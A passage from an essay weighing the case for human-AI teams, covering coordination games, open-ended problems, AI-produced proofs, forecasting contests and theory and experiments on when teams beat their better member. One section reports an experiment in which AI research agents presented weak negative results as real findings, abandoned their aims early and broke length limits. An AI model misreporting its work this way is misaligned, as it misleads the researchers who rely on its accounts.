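The game experiments support part of the case for human-machine teams. An AI that plays superbly can still fail when the result depends on matching other people's choices, because it doesn't know what those people do or want. To address this, Carroll and colleagues used recordings of human play, Hu and colleagues removed arbitrary habits, and Crandall and colleagues added messages, but none of them added a person to check the AI's moves. Cicero learned how people play and negotiate from thousands of Diplomacy players, who had no say in its moves. A driverless car likewise needs to understand the drivers, cyclists and pedestrians around it, but that need exists whether or not a person is at the wheel.

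The argument that conventions call for human involvement is more convincing where conventions change quickly. An AI trained on last year's behaviour may misread a new custom that everyone present understands. How much this matters depends on how quickly the system can learn from what it sees, compared with how quickly a person could step in. An agent that never updates would need help much more often than one that can learn by watching and asking questions.

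Many of these decisions, such as reading a scan or predicting a leak in a water pipe, aren't games. Tumours and pipes don't adapt to what the decision-maker expects. These tasks are non-zero-sum only in the loose sense that everyone can benefit from a right answer. They involve no partner to coordinate or share conventions with, so the failures in Overcooked and Diplomacy give no reason to expect similar failures here.

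### Zero-sum does not mean narrow

The four-premise argument pairs narrow with zero-sum, and open-ended with non-zero-sum. This makes each pair of properties look like one, but they are independent.

| | Opposed interests | Shared interests or no opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Chess, Go | Hanabi, predicting protein structures |
| Open-ended | War, a lawsuit over a fixed sum | Planning a city's hospitals |

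War is highly open-ended because commanders can invent weapons, deceive each other, bring in allies or change their aims halfway through. It is also intensely adversarial, though not strictly zero-sum, since both sides can lose and both may gain from a ceasefire. A lawsuit over a fixed sum is closer to zero-sum, apart from the legal fees, but it is still open-ended because nobody can list in advance every argument the lawyers might raise. The minimax theorem helps little in either case because it applies to games whose moves and payoffs are already known.

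Protein-structure prediction is a narrow task with no opponent. It involves working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and researchers can score the answer against shapes measured in the laboratory. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold needed only plenty of known structures to learn from and a clear measure of success to become extremely good at it.

Overcooked and Hanabi are also narrow, with fixed rules and a score that a computer can calculate, so open-endedness can't explain why AI had trouble with human partners in those games. Cicero succeeded in a game with a fixed board and a known way to win, which doesn't show that AI can manage alone when nobody has defined what counts as winning.

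### Preferences that only the affected people can supply

Proponents of teams have a better reply, based more on people's aims than on their conventions. In a cooperative setting, the people affected may have aims that no system can identify without them, whereas an opponent's aim in a two-player zero-sum game is known because it is the opposite of the AI's.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from Overcooked. A player dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes, but the AI partner still adds onions to the pot, which ruins the player's plan and produces a mixed soup worth nothing. The AI had learned to work with many styles of play, but all of them aimed for the highest score. The paper proposes training the AI with partners who have varied tastes, including ones that lower the score, so that it can recognise a person's tastes from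 their actions.

In the fourth setting that Paliskara and colleagues studied, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user clearly stated a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent serving everyone honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. In 94% to 99% of the separate agents' completed orders and bookings, the agent that finalised the arrangement had been sent the request, but the message had reached the text it was working from in only 47% to 67%. When the researchers reran Opus 5's failures and blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages, the agents honoured the request in 73% of runs, compared with 46% of reruns without the block.

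Those were simple requests that people could state beforehand, but people often find out what they want only when they see the options. A patient may not know how much nausea an extra two months of life is worth to her until a doctor offers her the choice, and her answer may differ from that of another patient with the same disease and history. The reply succeeds on this point, because such a patient has to take part in her own case, which makes the result the work of a human-machine team by definition.

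However, this reply makes the patient indispensable, while proponents usually have in mind a team that includes the doctor. The patient's preferences determine which outcome is best for her, but they don't help predict what each drug will do, and an AI might predict that better without a doctor's corrections. The reply is also harder to apply to a power grid or a road network, where a single decision can affect millions of people who want different things. They can't all take part each time, so an engineer in the control room would be choosing on their behalf and, like an AI, would need some other way of knowing what they want.

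## Whether open-ended problems favour people

A chess program has a complete list of legal moves, a full view of the board and a fixed definition of winning, while someone planning a city's hospitals has no equivalent of these. The third premise holds that such problems need human judgment, but "open-ended" covers at least five properties, and some of them are as hard for people as for software.

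### What "open-ended" can mean

When the goal is unclear, people have an advantage if the goal is their own, or if they can tell that a result meets the stated target but doesn't achieve what was intended. AI can be bad at this. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

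An open-ended problem may have more possible solutions than anyone can list. A town that wants fewer road deaths, for example, could lower a speed limit, rebuild a junction or move a school gate. A person with wide experience might think of something that a program choosing from a fixed list could not. But language models don't choose from a fixed list either, and the evidence on their ideas is mixed. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes tests of models from 2024 and 2025 in which judges found a language model's research ideas more novel but less feasible than researchers' ideas. After experts carried out the projects, the novelty advantage disappeared and reviewers rated the human projects higher. Research agents also explored a narrower range of questions than people do.

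Feedback on open-ended problems may be slow or absent. A chess program can play millions of games and learn from every result, while a town that builds a flood barrier may wait thirty years for a flood to test it. This makes it harder to train an AI by rewarding success, but it also makes it harder for people to learn. A psychiatrist who advises a parole board, for example, may never find out what became of most of the prisoners. People can fall back on theory, analogy and other people's experience, but much of that is in writing that language models have been trained on.

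If conditions change, people have an advantage only until the software has the new information, as with new customs. Software that reads an announcement that a bridge has closed can adjust at once, just as an engineer who hears it can.

Finally, the decisive fact may be missing from the data, which is the property that Paul Meehl's example of the broken leg illustrates.

Medicine, road safety and infrastructure have these properties to different degrees, and so do problems within medicine. A radiologist looking for cancer on a scan has a clear question and often gets a biopsy result within weeks. A frail patient deciding whether to treat the cancer may have no settled goal and will never learn how the other choice would have turned out. Only the patient's decision is open-ended in most of these ways.

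### The broken leg

Meehl, an American psychologist, gave this example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A sociologist uses an equation based on a professor's age, subject and personality to predict a 90% probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would abandon the equation's prediction, because the equation has no term for something as rare as a broken leg.

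Meehl nevertheless favoured statistical methods. In a later preface, which Pollock excerpts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cites a count of 136 studies from many fields. People's informal judgment was more accurate than a statistical method in no more than 5% of them.

He and his colleagues also warned that people see broken legs too often. When people can overrule an equation whenever a case seems special, they tend to overturn more correct predictions than wrong ones. A real broken leg is a fact that anyone can confirm and that almost settles the outcome, unlike a feeling that this patient is different from the others.

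The psychologist Gordon Allport argued, in a passage that Meehl quotes, that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, a particular one doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so. That is true, since the individual may differ from the group in ways that matter. But anyone who departs from the group's rate needs a reason that predicts better than the rate does, and the 136 studies suggest that people's reasons usually don't.

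The doctor in Meehl's story also has an advantage that better data can remove. If software can read the professor's medical record, or his message cancelling the evening, it has the same fact. Language models make this much easier because they can use notes and letters that nobody has converted into numbers. Software will still miss some facts, such as what a patient mentions only when a nurse sits down with her, but the nurse can add them to the record and let the software predict again. She is then an essential part of a human-machine team because she supplies information, which doesn't show that she is better than the software at working out what the information implies.

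### Mathematics: an open search with a checkable answer

Nobody can list the possible proofs of a theorem in advance, but people or software can check every step of a finished proof. Mathematics is therefore a test case for problems where the options can't be listed but success is easy to recognise.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems is whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Live Science reports, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to find a solution, which the company published on 8 September. Their computer-checked proof shows that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

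On 20 November the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof, produced with heavy AI help, that blowup can happen with no outside force. Terence Tao describes it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026), along with a similar result by the same pair and Matei Coiculescu for fluids without viscosity. The unforced result is stronger. It also answers the question that allows a force, because that force can be zero.

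A team therefore went further than the agents, but it finished ten weeks later, when OpenAI's result was already public. To isolate what the mathematicians added, someone would have to give the same models the unforced problem without the mathematicians' help. It is also unclear how independent OpenAI's agents were. Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the automated proof began with an idea from a rival team.

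The division of work is easier to see in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams. The paper refutes two assumptions that computer scientists had used to argue that many other problems have no faster algorithm. The first was that the time needed to find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers grows essentially as n², and the new algorithm lowers the exponent to 1.9992. The second was that the time needed to find the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network grows essentially as n³, and that exponent falls to 2.9995. Vassilevska Williams explains in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. They improved on what the AI had produced alone, though the model might have made the same improvement if asked.

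Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song claim a smaller part in their November paper on minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points in a network with the lowest total weight. The paper presents a deterministic algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, a goal that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas, which they verified, simplified and clarified, were "entirely generated by AI".

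Software can verify a proof once a person or an AI has written it in a formal language, as with both Navier–Stokes results. Simplifying and clarifying the proof helps human readers but doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. So an open-ended search doesn't by itself require human judgment, at least where software can check whether it has succeeded. People did choose these problems, but most had been famous for years. Choosing a new problem that will turn out to matter is a different skill, which a proof checker can't assess.

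### Forecasting: a delayed but definite answer

A forecaster has to cope with missing facts and changing conditions, and gets no feedback until the outcome is known. But the questions are precise, and nearly everyone accepts the answers.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a regular Cup that people and bots can both enter. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, some bots placed 37th of 551 entrants in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 that autumn and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. These rankings overstate how well the bots did, since many people answered only a few questions. Among entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, the summer 2025 bot came 37th of 51. In September 2026, AI systems took first and second place, the first time an AI had won, as AFP reports in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

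Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson and Bash (2025), in *Q2 AI Benchmark Results*, found that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, a gap that chance would produce about once in 100,000 tries. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, reports a gap of 0.26 points per question for questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie.

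On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to the true outcome. A gap of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the true outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%. A gap of 0.26 points is the difference between 50.13% and 50%.

Neither contest tested forecasts that combined people and AI, but under the scoring rule a combination could well have won the second one. Suppose the professionals put an event at 55% and the bots at 45%. Whether or not the event happens, a forecast of 50% scores about 0.5 points above the midpoint of the two teams' scores, because on a logarithmic scale losing some probability lowers the score more than gaining the same amount raises it. The professionals finished only 0.13 points above the midpoint, so if the teams often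 disagreed by ten percentage points or more, a plain average of their forecasts would have beaten both. Metaculus has both sets of forecasts and could check. This result depends on the teams' scores being so close. If the bots pulled well ahead, an equal average would start to score worse than the bots alone.

ForecastBench, another contest, is closer to a real test. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the contest, compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. For some questions, entrants receive the current price on a prediction market, which pools the bets of many people. An AI that starts from this price and adjusts it combines human and machine judgment in a simple way.

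Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the entrants with the prices they had received. Of those with enough settled questions to test, 442 did worse than the price and would have improved by copying it. None beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of entrants tested. An AI system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. Adding either AI or expert human judgment to the crowd's produced no measurable gain. A market price may already reflect so many opinions that one more adds little.

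### Work that software can't easily score

People eventually agree on whether a proof is correct or a forecast was accurate, but they never reach such agreement about much other work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. They still expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly.

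Their main evidence is an experiment that all three worked on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit and additional computing credit to write a paper worthy of a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

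The agents completed all the engineering without help and proposed directions that closely resembled the original researchers'. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

A lack of feedback doesn't explain all of this. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. Those reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats when they needed to start again. They even broke strict length limits, which any program can check. A human supervisor could have told them to change course, but an AI reviewer with the authority to stop the project might have helped too.

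The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.8, though a repeat on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. The experiment is good evidence that those agents could not do this kind of research alone. It did not test teams of researchers and agents, so it supports the case for teams only indirectly. It also cannot show that the chasm is growing, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives that part of the claim some support. The three measures on which Epoch AI found progress speeding up are mostly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that other tasks may not have sped up as much.

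Inside OpenAI, people and agents divide the work roughly as Kapoor and colleagues would expect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, though a company might keep people in that role to retain control even if agents were better at it. The company's figures on agent performance only loosely match the divide between verifiable and open-ended work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of multi-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Code is usually easier to test than research, so verifiability can't be the only thing that determines how hard a task is for AI.

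METR's latest results are the main reply to Kapoor and colleagues. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on those with checkable answers. In one hard-to-score task, a model designs a new test of AI ability, and METR's researchers judge the test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were "clearly below the bar" a year ago and that newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". But METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, so the bar may not be very high. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

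Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He cites a benchmark from the non-profit Redwood Research in which experts and models both score more than a thousand conceptual arguments. If the trend since 2023 continues, the models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. He also cites a benchmark of realistic legal work on which GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. That is rapid progress, but a law firm would still need people to do the remaining tasks. Todd accepts that AI may be improving more slowly at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing than at other skills.

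Both sides can be right, since AI can improve at open-ended work while improving faster at verifiable work. The third premise depends more on how AI compares with people than on how its performance compares across tasks, and the gap between AI and people on open-ended work seems to be narrowing wherever it has been measured.

This evidence is unavoidably biased towards tasks that can be scored, because nobody can chart progress without a score. AI may be doing badly at the tasks that can't be scored, but nobody can show that people do them better either. If experts can't agree on whether a hospital plan was good, they can't show that a planner working with AI produces better plans than the AI does alone, and they would need some other reason to keep the planner.

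## When a team can beat its better member

One argument for pairing a person with an AI seems to need no evidence. It holds that the person can always accept the AI's answer, so the team can't do worse than the AI alone, and it does better if the person catches even one mistake.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show formally in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that someone who combines evidence perfectly never makes worse decisions, on average, when given more evidence, since they can ignore it if it is worthless. But combining evidence perfectly requires knowing how reliable the person and the AI each are, and when they tend to be wrong together. Amin and colleagues think people in most real settings are far from knowing this.

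So the option has no downside only if the person knows when not to use it and using it adds no delay or cost. If a driver takes two seconds to check a car's decision to brake, the delay does harm even when she agrees with the car.

### How well a person has to choose

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 80%, and their errors are independent, so the person is still right 80% of the time when the AI is wrong. Both are right in 72% of cases, only the AI in 18%, only the person in 8%, and neither in 2%. The team gives their shared answer when they agree, and the person decides when they disagree.

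Let h be the rate of correct overrides, the share of that 8% in which the person sticks to the right answer. Let f be the rate of mistaken overrides, the share of the 18% in which the person rejects the AI's right answer. Then

team accuracy = 0.90 + 0.08h − 0.18f

A person with perfect judgment (h = 1, f = 0) would raise the team's accuracy to 98%. A person who never gives way (h = f = 1) would lower it to 80%, and one who decides by coin toss would lower it to 85%. The team beats the AI only if f is below 0.44h, so the person must be more than twice as likely to hold firm when right as when wrong. Someone who holds firm 75% of the time when right and 25% of the time when wrong brings the team to 91.5%. If that person held firm only 50% of the time when right, the team would score 89.5%, and the AI would do better alone.

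With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the person and the AI would disagree in about 206 of 1,000 cases, and the AI would be right in 198 of them. The limit on f therefore falls to about 0.04h, which means the person would have to be about 25 times as likely to hold firm when right as when wrong. Even a perfect reviewer could correct only eight cases, and would have to judge all 1,000 to find them.

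Accuracy can be misleading because it counts every mistake equally. If missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy, a doctor who overrides the AI only by ordering extra biopsies might help patients overall while lowering accuracy. But the hospital might get much of the same benefit by setting the software to flag more patients.

### Shared mistakes

The first example assumes independent errors, which is generous because people and AI often find the same cases hard. If the errors instead have a correlation of one third, both are wrong in 6% of cases and only the person is right in 4%. The best possible team score then falls from 98% to 94%, and the limit on f falls from 0.44h to 0.29h. At a correlation of two thirds, the highest possible with these accuracies, the person is wrong whenever the AI is, so overriding the AI can't help.

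People and machines sometimes make different mistakes, which can make it useful to combine their answers. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and several image classifiers sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. A statistical model then combined answers in pairs, accounting for each member's confidence. It estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's underlying confidence scores and a machine's, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two machines.

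Mixed pairs therefore had more to gain, but they beat both pairs of people and pairs of machines only when the person and the machine were about equally accurate. Steyvers and colleagues did not compare mixed pairs with the better member working alone. The comparison with pairs of machines is still useful, because a company that wants a check on its AI can use a second AI instead of a person. However, these classifiers had all learned from the same collection of photographs, so two AI systems built more differently might have shared fewer mistakes.

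*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96 on questions from ForecastBench and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. Part of the first correlation probably comes from comparing probabilities with yes-or-no outcomes. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every yes-or-no question have perfectly correlated errors, because both are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. Asking the model to take a contrarian view lowered the correlation to 0.50 on ForecastBench and to −0.34 on the experiments, the only time a change of prompt made the correlation negative.

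The sign matters to someone who doesn't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder prove that if the errors are independent or negatively correlated, and the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum connection with the truth, a forecaster can use them in a way that is sure to help on average. With positively correlated errors, the forecaster can be sure of gaining only if

γ < δ × n

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the forecaster thinks possible, δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the forecaster's unaided forecasts that is noise. The more the errors overlap, the better the AI or the worse the forecaster has to be for the condition to hold, which makes it more tempting to leave the forecaster out. Even a forecaster who meets the condition is sure only of beating their own unaided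 forecasts, which is augmentation, not synergy.

Overlap also causes a problem when the AI is right. Suppose a doctor starts at even odds, looks at an X-ray and puts the chance of a fracture at 75%. An AI that has read the same X-ray also estimates 75%. If she treats this as separate evidence, she will raise her estimate to 90%, although she has learned nothing new. Amin and colleagues show that such double counting can make a person with a weak AI do worse than the person alone. When the person already has most of the AI's evidence, the best choice is always to let either the person or the AI decide alone.

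*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists mistakenly treated an AI's predictions as independent of their own information. They also gave the predictions too little weight, and seeing them did not improve the radiologists' performance on average.

### Corrections in both directions

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of the override arithmetic that doesn't assume independent errors. Suppose the team never departs from an answer that both members share. Its result can then differ from the AI's only through overrides, and from the person's only when the person gives way to the AI:

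- The team's right answers minus the AI's equal correct overrides minus mistaken overrides.
- The team's right answers minus the person's equal the times the person rightly gave way minus the times the person wrongly gave way.

Synergy requires both differences to be positive. When the person and the AI disagree, the team's final answer must be right more often than wrong, both in the cases where it adopts the person's answer and in those where it adopts the AI's. If the AI is more accurate than the person, only the cases where the team adopts the person's answer need checking, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person.

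The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, so it is hard to dispute, but a hospital can't use it to predict whether its doctors will choose well.

Campagner and colleagues applied it to seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's and then made a final decision.

| Task | AI | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides |
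|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation, small bowel | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
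| Colorectal lesions | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

The last three rows show synergy. In the knee study, the radiologists correctly overrode the AI 202 times but wrongly overrode it 238 times, so the team did worse than the AI alone, though better than the radiologists alone. In the colorectal study, the endoscopists made nearly four correct overrides for each mistaken one. They also deferred to the AI correctly 827 times and wrongly 540 times, so both conditions held.

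Both studies with a real AI found synergy, but only one of the five with a simulated AI did. A simulated AI may make mistakes on different cases than a real one would, so those five studies are weaker evidence for or against synergy. The spinal study found the largest gain but used only 12 images.

In all three studies with synergy, the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI, though only barely in the spinal study. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than both the clinicians and the team. No team in these studies beat an AI that was more accurate than its user, which is the case that matters most for the claim that teams will stay ahead as AI improves.

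In the four studies without synergy, clinicians mostly stuck to their own answers, whether or not those were right. They kept their first answer 85% to 91% of the time when only that answer was right, and refused the AI's answer 59% to 84% of the time when only the AI was right. These counts come from Campagner and colleagues, but they don't suggest the excessive deference that the paper blames, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI leads clinicians to stop correcting it.

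The colorectal team also broke the rule about shared answers. In 418 cases, endoscopists dropped an answer that they and the AI had both given. Dropping it was right in 245 of those cases and wrong in 173. A second theorem covers this team because it applies even with such departures, provided that they are right at least as often as they are wrong.

A team can be right to reject an answer that both members would give alone. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI, using separate evidence, each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A patient with one flag has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. If that is too low to justify treatment, neither the doctor nor the AI would treat anyone alone. A patient with both flags has an 83% chance of being ill, so the team can treat that patient. The override arithmetic doesn't count this gain, because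 the two members never disagree about whether to treat.

### Why confidence is not enough

A team that settles disagreements by following whoever is more confident can do worse than even its least accurate member. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that the same is true of any fixed rule for turning the members' stated probabilities into an answer, unless the rule in effect always follows the same member. Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions where the aim is to be right as often as possible. It assumes that each member is calibrated, so that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and that the rule uses no other information and no element of chance.

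Fifteen imaginary patients show how this can happen.

| Patients | Doctor's probability of disease | AI's probability of disease | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 2 |

The doctor gives ten patients a 90% probability of having the disease, and nine of them have it. She gives five others 40%, and two have it, so she is calibrated. The AI is also calibrated. If each diagnoses the disease whenever the probability is above 50%, each gets 12 of the 15 patients right. They disagree on two patients, and the more confident member is wrong both times, so following that member gets only 11 right. Averaging the probabilities does no better.

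The theorem has one exception. When a calibrated member gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, they are never wrong in those cases, so the team can safely follow them. A doctor could therefore leave every decision to the AI except when she knows a fact that settles the matter, like the professor's broken leg. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because she may be wrong far more than 5% of the time in the cases where the AI disagrees with her.

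This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that teams usually fail. Peng and colleagues describe two ways a team can still beat its better member. The first requires the members to be independent, which nobody can guarantee for a person and an AI. The second is to learn from past cases how their answers and mistakes are related. Anyone who had seen enough patients like these fifteen would know to answer "no disease" whenever the doctor and the AI disagree, and would get 13 right, one more than either member alone.

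Information of this kind helped in the photograph experiment. At the highest level of distortion, mixed pairs scored 64% when the model used only the members' answers, and 75% when it also used their confidence and had learned which categories each member tended to confuse.

### Sending each case to the right member

A team can more easily learn who is right when its two members disagree if each is clearly better at some recognisable type of case. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, illustrate this with a doctor and an algorithm that each rate the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctor's average error is 0.75 grades and the algorithm's is 0.50. Half the patients are type A and half are type B. For each type, the team gives the better member's rating three quarters of the weight.

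| | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Team's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller differences** | | | |
| Type A | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Type B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| **Larger differences** | | | |
| Type A | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Type B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The team weighs its members equally well in both halves of the table, but it beats the algorithm only in the second half, where their strengths differ more. The team can achieve synergy even if both members find the same type of case harder, as long as their relative strengths differ enough. Donahue and colleagues also prove that synergy is impossible in their model if one member is at least as good as the other on every type of case. A person may therefore still improve on an AI that is better on average, but only if the person is better on some type of case.

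The gains can also be unfair. In the second half of the table, type B patients would have been better off with the doctor alone, whose error was 0.35, compared with the team's 0.46. Donahue and colleagues prove that whenever a team in their model achieves synergy, at least one type of case does no better with the team than with the person alone.

Their model also rules out synergy when each member's weight is the same on every type of case. This result depends on Donahue and colleagues' assumption that the team's error on each type lies between its members' errors. An average can have a smaller error than either member, which is how a plain average could beat both the professionals and the bots in the forecasting example. If one person guesses that a bridge repair will take 80 days, another guesses 120, and it takes 100, their average is exactly right.

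If the members have different strengths, software can decide who handles each case. In "learning to defer", researchers train a program, often called a router, on past cases with known outcomes. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes the basic version, in which the router sends each case to one of several experts and aims to minimise the loss from that expert's decision. In a human-machine team, the experts would include a person and an AI. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) develops methods that simultaneously train the AI to make predictions and to recognise when to pass a case on. Both works also prove that a router that does well enough on its training objective will divide cases almost as well as possible.

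Learning to defer is a form of delegation, and it fixes the main flaw in the free-option argument because the person no longer has to judge when to intervene. Agarwal and colleagues similarly argue that, unless radiologists can learn to use the AI's predictions properly, the best system gives each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and seldom to a radiologist with the AI's help.

But the router needs a long record of how both members have performed, and that record goes out of date when a hospital installs a new model or hires new staff. The record will also contain few very unusual cases, so the router may not send them to the doctor, even though these are the cases where people most often hope to be useful.

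### Answers that neither member had

Most of these models treat the person and the AI as two sources of finished answers, which someone then chooses between or blends. In the first example, both members are wrong in 2% of cases, so choosing between their answers can't make the team right more than 98% of the time. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves more generally that a team that only selects among its members' answers can never beat someone who always picks the best of those answers. To do better, the team has to produce answers that no member gave.

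A team can beat its better member by averaging numbers or by discussing the problem. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia and an AI suspects heart failure. The doctor objects that the patient's ankles aren't swollen, the AI asks about recent travel, and the patient mentions a long flight. Both then think of a blood clot in the lung, which neither had considered. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive limits on what teams can achieve, but they state that these limits don't apply to conversations that generate new answers. The theorem of Peng and colleagues doesn't apply to such conversations either, because its rule uses only two probabilities.

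This is the most important gap in the theory for open-ended problems, where the hard part is often thinking of a good option. It doesn't automatically favour people, because discussion can also lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, and two AI systems can discuss a patient with each other. In the example, either member could have asked about the flight.

The models also leave out most of the time, effort and training that teamwork takes. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that the usual definition of synergy ignores these too, along with the size of the gain. A team that gets one more case right in 10,000 counts as a success even if every decision takes twice as long. They add that nobody can measure synergy until the right answers are known, and that it may disappear when the AI or its users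 change.

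## Experiments comparing people, AI and both together

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pools 370 results from 106 earlier experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together.

The experiments used different scores, such as accuracy, error and quality. To compare them, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g:

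g = J × (team's average score − baseline's average score) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how much they vary. J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small experiments. If s is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored about 2.3 points below the baseline. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it.

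| Results included | Team compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All | Better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI stronger than people | Better member | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People stronger than AI | Better member | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Decision tasks | Better member | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | Better member | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

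The results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to how any particular team will do. It probably isn't too low, however. A preference among journals for studies in which teams did well would have raised it, and the researchers found no sign of such a bias when they tested for it. They did find signs of one in the comparison with people alone, so the figure of 0.64 may be too high.

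### Who was stronger to begin with

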